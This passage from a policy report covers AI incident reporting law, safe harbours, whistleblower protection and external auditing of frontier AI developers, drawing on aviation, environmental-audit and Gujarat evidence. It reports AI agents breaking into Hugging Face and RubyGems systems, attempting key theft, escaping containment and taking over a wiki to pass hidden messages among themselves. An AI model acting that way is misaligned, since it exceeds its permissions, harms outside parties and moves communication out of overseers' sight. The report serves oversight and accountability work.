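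OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but said they did so for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

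The researchers said that OpenAI had not told RubyGems either. Willison points out that, if so, OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face incident, or found it and kept quiet. An overseer who relies on the company's reports can't tell which of these happened.

### Did the law require a report?

In July 2025, only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

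Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The reports go to the authorities, so the public may never see them.

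Whether the EU's duty applies depends on two questions. The first is whether the event was a "serious incident", which under the Act covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A break-in that injures nobody does not clearly fit the definition, although it fits the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches.

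The second question is whether the model was on the market, because Article 55's duties begin only then. OpenAI says an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also reproduced one of the exploits and copied some of Hugging Face's private data. The AI Office could therefore argue that the duty applied. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

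According to a guide in the National Law Review, developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Legislators narrowed the definition late in the bill's passage, so most kinds of incident now count only if they cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. The exception is deception of the developer, which counts without any injury if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

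Pho reported that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. SB 53 expressly excludes tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, says this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. Even if the exclusion does not apply, a prosecutor would have to show that the agents' deception had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

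| Incident | Reportable under the EU AI Act? | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Probably. The agents breached another company's servers, and a released model took part. | No, according to the state. It injured nobody and caused no catastrophe. |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Unclear. It depends on whether the agents breached anything and whether their model was on the market. | Probably not, because there is no known injury or catastrophic risk. |

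An incident can also be alarming without fitting any category. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts over two months, mostly to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. Fortune (2026) found that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The Next Web and Fortune wrote that the European Commission had confirmed receiving a report, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case.

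After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had signed such a standard, the Code of Practice, but the Code has a gap for misalignment that causes no harm. An overseer would learn most from these near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because they reveal weak controls while the damage is still small.

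### Proposals to amend SB 53

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. Constantin quotes OpenAI's definition of a serious incident, which covers "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

OpenAI's amendment would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and might have covered the RubyGems one because of the attempted key theft. It would probably have missed the wiki incident, and it would miss any escape that stayed within the developer's own systems. If most of the 80-plus escapes alleged in California's complaint stayed inside OpenAI, most would go unreported. It would be better to require a report whenever a model gets past a control meant to contain it, whether or not it then harms anyone.

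California legislators are considering wider changes. At a hearing in October, they questioned AI executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). In December, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported a proposal to station independent auditors inside the leading companies. A spokesperson for the governor's office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state had designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

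### Looking before anything goes wrong

Periodic risk reports are due on a schedule, so they don't depend on agreement about what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page from the state's emergency office (Cal OES), gives the default interval as three months, but the developer can set another reasonable schedule. Legislators made these summaries confidential, so outside researchers can't check them. The state also sees only what the developer chose to assess and summarise. A report covering April to June 2026 could have mentioned the message board, but only if its writers knew what their colleagues had seen in May.

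An overseer can learn more by asking its own questions. The AI Office can demand documents and information by a deadline it sets, and fine a developer for incomplete answers. Its October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which may lead to formal investigations, covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews article, says the Office sent the requests because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

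Requests work only if the overseer knows what to ask for, but a broad request can cover events the overseer has never heard of. On 3 August 2026, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 colleagues told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents. One category covered any earlier incident in which an OpenAI agent had entered a computer system without permission. Nobody outside OpenAI had yet connected the company to the attack on RubyGems, but the wording was broad enough to include it. The letter asked OpenAI only to keep the documents, so the attorneys general would need a subpoena or a lawsuit to read them.

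Inspection relies least on the developer's honesty. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using source code if necessary. It can do this when a developer's answers are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk, but the Act sets no routine schedule. These evaluations also mainly show what a model can do, while the July failure concerned how OpenAI ran its test environments. To find such a weakness, inspectors would have to examine the test systems, read their logs and talk to the staff who run them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar by posting resident inspectors at power plants.

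Singer and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. More reporting channels would help, but the main obstacle is that developers often have good reasons to keep incidents to themselves.

### The reporting trap

A company could reasonably conclude from recent cases that staying silent about an incident is safer than disclosing it. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it received the letter from 15 attorneys general, a subpoena, a lawsuit and an EU request for information. Anthropic also received an EU request after it disclosed break-ins by its own models. After the RubyGems incident, OpenAI faced no public consequences for four months.

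The comparison exaggerates the reward for silence. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI might not have been able to hide its role for long. The RubyGems incident also became public eventually, which damaged OpenAI's credibility. But most near misses have no outside victim to report them.

A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose an investigation costs a developer 100 and half of those that report an incident face one. Reporting then costs 50 on average. If outsiders discover only one concealed incident in ten, and a developer caught concealing pays 200, silence costs 20. The overseer can make reporting the cheaper choice in three ways:

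- raise the cost of being caught concealing from 200 to more than 500
- discover more than one in four concealed incidents
- cut the cost of an investigation for those that report from 100 to less than 40

The third way is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a developer from some sanction if it meets a stated condition, such as prompt reporting. The EU offers very little protection of this kind. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, but it can still investigate or fine the company that reported.

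### What aviation and environmental law offer

American aviation has dealt with the same problem since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. They told their airline, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system the next year. It soon handed the system to NASA, which pilots found easier to trust because it has no power to punish them.

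Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46 sets out the terms on which someone who broke a rule can avoid a fine or a suspended licence:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
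- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it

The protection is partial. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of one from another source, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

On these terms, the Hugging Face break-in would probably not qualify, because it harmed someone else. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would have been ideal to report. CAISI could play NASA's role for AI, as it can't penalise anyone either, but it would need a legal guarantee that prosecutors could not simply demand its files.

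Aviation's system protects individuals, but AI incident laws require companies to report, so the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy is closer to what AI would need. A company that finds its own violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious actual harm. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

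In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short studied companies that used this policy. After companies reported themselves, the agency inspected them less often than it otherwise would have. Their compliance and environmental performance still improved, which suggests that the lighter treatment was justified. Because the companies chose to come forward, the study can't fully separate the effect of the policy from the kind of company that used it.

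The evidence on what companies report about themselves is less encouraging. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared self-reported violations with those that inspectors found, and the self-reported ones tended to be minor. An AI safe harbour might likewise bring in many reports of late paperwork and few of escaped AI agents. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if the agency had recently inspected them or taken action against them. A safe harbour therefore works better alongside inspection, but state regulators almost never inspect AI developers.

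### Does immunity excuse carelessness?

One objection to safe harbours is that a developer could take a shortcut, wait for something to go wrong, and then report it to escape punishment. In the condition for when care is the better choice, immunity reduces the sanction, S, but not the gain from the shortcut, G. If reporting always removed the whole sanction, a careless developer could keep its gain at no risk.

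The environmental policy suggests waiving the punishment but taking back the gain. Suppose a developer saves 100 by using a weak sandbox and the normal sanction is 400. If it reports a near miss in time, it pays 100 instead of 400. The developer then has a strong reason to report, but no longer profits from the shortcut. The gain can be difficult to measure, however. Engineers' wages are easy to count, but the value of reaching the market three weeks early is not. If the overseer underestimates the gain, developers keep some incentive to cut corners.

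A safe harbour for AI could also exclude deliberate violations and any incident that seriously harmed an outsider, and it could leave victims free to sue. Aviation's five-year rule would need changing, because a developer running thousands of agents may have several escapes in a month, whereas a pilot may break a rule once in a career. The developer would use up its immunity almost at once. It would make more sense to withdraw protection when the same safeguard fails again after the developer has promised to repair it.

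Even with these limits, some careless developers would get lighter penalties than they deserve. That is worth accepting for near misses that the overseer would otherwise never hear about, and so could not punish at all, but not for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim is likely to report anyway.

### Employees who come forward

Employees may know about a shortcut that their company has not reported or has not recognised as a problem. They have no deadline for disclosing it, and the law mainly affects whether they can do so without losing their jobs.

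SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report certain dangers, and it requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press reported that late changes to the bill excluded most people who work for AI companies and limited the safety problems staff can report mostly to those that have already injured or killed someone. The bill's text is somewhat broader on this last point, since staff can also use the internal channel to report violations of the Act itself, according to the California Legislature's summary.

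Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower law, and in some respects New York's and the EU's are wider than SB 53.

| Place | Main protection | Who it covers | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Employees who manage critical safety risks, but not contractors | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| California | Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected violations of any law |
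| New York | Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Suspected violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Illinois | Whistleblower Act, broadened in 2025 | Employees | Suspected violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |
| EU | Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act on 2 August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |

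The EU's protection covers the widest range of people, and the AI Office runs a secure channel for such reports. How much the Directive would help an engineer with a San Francisco employment contract is less certain. The protection applies to reports of breaches of the Act, so someone reporting a danger that the Act doesn't address may not be protected.

So far, insiders seem to have found the press more useful than these official channels. In July 2026, four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices told Reuters that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data from simultaneous model evaluations. Reuters also reported that earlier tests had turned up disconnected monitoring systems. The 15 attorneys general quoted both points in their August letter and demanded that OpenAI not punish anyone for lawful whistleblowing. SB 53 protects reports to managers, the attorney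 general and federal authorities, but it doesn't mention journalists. If those four people were employees, the law does little to reduce the risk they took.

The case of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in late May shows another gap in protection. In most of these places, team members would have struggled to qualify if they had gone to a regulator, because a few notes in a software store are hardly a specific danger of mass casualties, and the team may have had no reason to think that anyone had broken a law. A legislature could close this gap by protecting anyone, including contractors, who reports in good faith that a safeguard has failed. Regulators would then have to sort through more false alarms, but they would also hear from people who can see a problem weeks before their company's leaders understand it.

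## Checking developers' claims with outside auditors

Incident reports, risk summaries and answers to official questions all rely on what a developer says about itself. In an external audit, an outside party checks that account by examining whether the developer does what the law or its own framework requires. Besides testing the model, an auditor might compare raw test logs with the published results, read the record of a decision to release a model, or ask engineers whether a monitor was running.

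An audit adds little if the auditor has reasons to please the company. Enron, the American energy firm, and Wirecard, the German payments firm, both had outside auditors while they were committing fraud. Anyone who sets up an audit system has to decide who picks the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see, what question the auditor must answer, who receives the report and what happens after a bad finding.

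### Six choices in designing an audit

An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. If developers pick their own auditors, they can also shop around for a lenient one. An overseer can remove both incentives by assigning auditors itself, either at random or in rotation.

Auditors paid by the developer depend on it in a similar way, even when the two sides fix the fee in advance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a detailed proposal for auditing AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list alternatives such as a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers. They don't recommend one yet because there is little evidence on which works best. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in wider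 auditing.

Auditors' access can range from the interface that customers use to training logs, internal risk assessments and staff interviews. An auditor with only customer-level access can show that a model is able to write working attack code, but can't tell whether the company ran the tests it published.

An audit may cover less than its readers assume. As Brundage and colleagues explain, an auditor can be right about what it examined and still be wrong about the company. The audited model may behave better than the company's other models, or its settings may change after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may also protect its public product well but leave its training systems exposed. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public chatbot would have missed the danger.

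If only the developer receives the audit report, it can hide unfavourable findings. But publishing the full report may reveal security weaknesses, and the developer will press for vague wording. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and let the company publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

A bad audit finding can lead to anything from a private recommendation to a halt on releases. In the condition for when care is worthwhile, an audit raises p, the chance that a careless developer is penalised, only if somebody acts on the findings. If a clean report brings customers or cheaper insurance, and a careless developer can buy such a report, the audit also raises b, the chance that the developer gets a reward it hasn't earned.

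### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pick and pay auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000.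 At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, which the researchers chose at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
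- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

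Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning their auditors, and found that false reporting was routine. For particulates (fine particles and droplets in smoke), auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit and 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 59% over the limit and 19% in that band.

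The pattern was similar across all the pollutants. These figures follow from the researchers' estimates:

| | Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | Readings over the limit, according to auditors | Violations missing from the auditors' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 44.3% | 15.5% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 38.5% | 33.1% | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the reform applied, so the drop was not due to better auditors.

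About six months after the last audits, plants under the reform also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers thought those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

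However, the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because honest audits changed behaviour mainly where plants had reason to expect a severe penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

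Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but that comparison wasn't randomised. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win them business if they weren't randomly assigned.

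### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators face a conflict of interest similar to the one Gujarat's auditors once had. Developers pay some evaluators and decide who gets early access to the next model, so an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding may lose the chance to evaluate later models. No AI study measures how much this distorts reports, but Gujarat's auditors skewed their readings even under stricter formal rules than most AI evaluators face today.

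Back-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney with the same instrument and expect a similar result, but no instrument can measure whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate or whether its managers take warnings seriously.

An overseer can check some of a developer's claims by taking its own measurements. Its staff could rerun a random sample of the company's safety tests, confirm from access logs that outside evaluators had their twenty days of access, check that the audited model is the one customers use, or stage new escape attempts and count how many the monitor blocks. If a developer's framework states its promises in numbers, as the redrafted OpenAI clause does, overseers can check more of them.

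For matters of judgement, the nearest equivalent is to give a second auditor the same access and compare the conclusions. Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky here. If they earn more when they agree with each other, they have a reason to write what they expect a typical auditor to write, and an auditor who notices something unusual loses money.

The market for frontier AI audits is also smaller. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few companies train frontier models and few organisations can audit them. If six developers needed audits and four firms could do them, drawing lots would still prevent a developer from choosing a friendly firm, but each auditor would earn much of its income from one or two companies. Auditors also need time to learn how a frontier developer works. For complex businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer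 than a year.

Gujarat's regulator also acted on violations. In the year before the study, it cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. An AI overseer that reforms its audits but never acts on them shouldn't expect the same fall in bad behaviour.

### Paying for vigilance

Where no second measurement is possible, an overseer might pay auditors for each unsafe company they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how such payments can fail. The paper studies a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a licensed private regulator to show that it meets them. Unlike auditors, these regulators can slow down a company they catch, but paying them raises the same problem.

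Each regulator in the model decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. Investing costs 1 and raises its chance of catching an unsafe company from zero to 60%. Companies see whether their regulator has invested before they decide how safe to be.

The government has 1.2 to spend on the regulator for each company. Under a bounty, it pays only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. Under what the model's authors call a vigilant incentive, it always pays, unless it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. Their formulas give these average profits:

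| How companies behave | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: poor regulator | Vigilance: good regulator | Vigilance: poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row describes companies that good regulators can deter. A good regulator makes these companies behave well, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses its investment. Doubling the bounty wouldn't change this. In the model's simulations, regulators stop investing and companies behave as if there were no regulation. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty gives regulators a reason to exaggerate or invent violations.

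Under the vigilant incentive, a good regulator keeps its payment because it deters companies from unsafe development, while a poor one loses its payment when companies take advantage of it. An unconditional fee would favour the poor regulator, since both kinds would collect 1.2 and the poor one would have lower costs. For the incentive to work, the payment must exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator divided by 1 − q², where q is the chance that a poor regulator catches an unsafe company. If q is zero, as in the table, any payment above 1 is enough. If q is 0.5, the payment must exceed 1.33.

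The scheme doesn't make every regulator good. When companies are always safe, a poor regulator earns more than a good one, so some regulators grow complacent and unsafe companies return. Good regulators also lose money when companies are unsafe whatever regulators do. Bova and colleagues see some benefit in this, because regulators then stop investing where they can't deter anyone, so they are less likely to slow down companies whose risks are worth taking for society.

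The practical difficulty is that the government needs its own means of monitoring AI companies to discover what the regulator missed. Discovery can also be slow, as when outsiders took four months to connect OpenAI's agents to the attack on RubyGems. An overseer could therefore hold back part of each auditor's fee for a few years and release it only if no missed violation comes to light.

The model also leaves out collusion between companies and regulators, which was the main problem in Gujarat. But its lesson fits the experiment there, in which auditors under the reformed system received a fee whether a plant was clean or dirty, and earned less if a back-check contradicted them.

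### How much confidence an audit can give

Auditors' conclusions are only as strong as the evidence they have seen, so Brundage and colleagues propose that every AI audit state one of four levels of assurance.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents and a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
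| 2: moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, and hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Any model, decision or employee, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
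| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what happens inside it. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 was not yet feasible. They considered METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models to be among the first audits to reach level 1.

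OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why the level of an audit could matter. A level 2 auditor would interview staff and ask about past incidents, and might have heard about the agents' messages that an OpenAI team saw in late May. A level 1 audit of a released model would almost certainly have missed them. Stationing auditors inside California's leading AI companies, as has been proposed, would come closer to level 3 if they could look wherever they chose.

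The cost estimates are very uncertain, but the fees are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million audit would equal 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which the stricter duties in California and Illinois begin. Developers are more likely to object to the staff time, the risk of leaks and any delay to a release than to the fees.

### Illinois, the White House accord and the EU Code

California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, but Illinois has one. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Latham & Watkins' client guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

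The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

This table compares both arrangements with Gujarat's reform:

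| | Gujarat's reformed audits | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The researchers, by lot | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer |
| What can the auditor see? | The plant and its emissions | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Not covered by the December deadlines |
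| What question does it answer? | How much does the plant pollute? | Has the developer substantially complied with the Act? | Do the company's safety controls work? |
| Who receives the report? | The plant and the regulator | The developer, then state officials and the public in redacted form | An independent committee of the company's board |
| What can a bad finding lead to? | A fine, closure or loss of electricity | Recommendations, and possibly a lawsuit by the attorney general | Action by the company's own safety team |

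Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence" and disclose any conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses the auditor and pays it every year, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform. The provisions that Latham & Watkins describes also include no official re-check of the auditor's work. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a fee to pay for administering the law. Legislators could extend that fee to cover audits and let a state agency assign the auditors.

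The contents of the Illinois report are more promising. The report must describe every material departure from the Act, give the reasons for each and recommend improvements. It must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The lead auditor must sign it, and Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that this requirement has improved results in financial auditing. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general also gets a redacted copy. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

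An Illinois auditor will still be limited by any vagueness in the developer's framework, so the audit will be most useful when the developer has made precise promises.

The White House accord leaves more open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors. But the gap matters regardless, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

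The order of the deadlines is also awkward. According to Stan, the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls. An auditor may therefore agree the scope of its work before it knows which standards it will check against. The companies only aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January, and the government can't penalise a company that misses any of these dates.

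The EU Code of Practice takes a third approach, requiring signatories to arrange independent external evaluations of their most capable models, including after release. These evaluations mainly test models, so they don't replace a check on whether the company follows its own procedures. A developer doesn't need to bring in outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already assessed or if it can't find qualified evaluators.

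Both exemptions have a sensible purpose. Repeating a full evaluation after every minor update would waste scarce expertise, and a company can't hire qualified evaluators if none are available. But the developer first judges whether its model is similar enough to be exempt, and a developer that searches half-heartedly for evaluators is more likely to find none and qualify for the other exemption. The AI Office could reduce the second problem by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and granting the exemption only when nobody on it is available.

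### Are there enough auditors?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR has 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research has 15 to 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's requirements to reduce the number of eligible auditors further, because financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

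There are also few developers. For example, if six companies each needed ten auditors for half a year, the work would take 30 person-years. A field of a few hundred people could do that, although most of them already have other work. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels, but couldn't yet meet demand if every developer wanted the highest level.

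The shortage makes independence harder to secure. In other industries, a common warning sign is a single client providing more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, and an AI auditor with only a handful of possible clients could easily depend on one for more than that. Many experts also own shares in the companies they used to work for. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who directly owns shares in a developer from leading its audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. They also suggest training academic researchers as auditors, which would bring in people with less at stake.

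### Can auditors keep secrets?

Developers have good reason to worry about what auditors see, because an auditor could leak a model's weights or carry ideas from one client to another. Other industries manage similar risks. Before a merger, for example, companies often let a separate team examine confidential records in a controlled environment, and keep that team out of decisions where the information would give an unfair advantage.

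Illinois allows developers to make auditors work on company premises, sign confidentiality agreements and follow limits on taking notes or copying documents. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could also make an audit impossible to verify. An auditor that can't keep notes will struggle to defend its conclusion, and a second auditor can't check its work. It would be better to store the auditor's working papers securely at the company, in a form that the company can't alter and the attorney general can inspect.

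Software may eventually let evaluators test a model while their questions and the developer's model both stay private. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. The company could still protect its secret, but it would get a worse report.

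### Does a clean report create false comfort?

A poor audit can be worse than none if customers, insurers and officials relax because of it. Under Gujarat's old audit system, 44% of readings were really over the limit. If auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there, about 34% of the readings they called compliant were over it too, so the regulator could learn very little from a clean result. Under the reformed system, that share was about 8%.

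Another risk of AI audits is that a true statement can sound broader than it is. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor that spends three weeks testing a system through its interface and finds no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The test didn't cover the company's unreleased models or its security, and a more skilled tester might have found such evidence. The company's marketing department could still shorten the finding to "independently audited".

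Stating the level of assurance on the first page and listing what the auditor did not examine would each make this harder. An expiry condition would also help. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate lapse or drop to a lower level when the developer makes a material change, such as giving a model new tools or loosening a filter. Illinois requires an audit once a year, but a frontier developer may release several models in that time, and it shouldn't use an auditor's finding about one model to sell a later one.

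## Setting penalties larger than the gain from a shortcut

A bad audit finding deters shortcuts only if the resulting penalty costs more on average than the shortcut saved. The four main laws on frontier AI set very different upper limits on fines:

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek it | Any fine so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, which imposes it directly | No |
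| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The attorney general, through a court | None publicly known |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The attorney general, through a court | No, because the law starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The attorney general, through a court | No, and its main duties start in 2028 |

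Two of the three states first proposed much higher maximum fines. California's SB 53 once allowed fines of up to $10 million, but legislators cut the maximum to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's legislature wanted $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). An amendment cut both amounts by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as a move towards California's level. Illinois then adopted the same two amounts as New York, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*.

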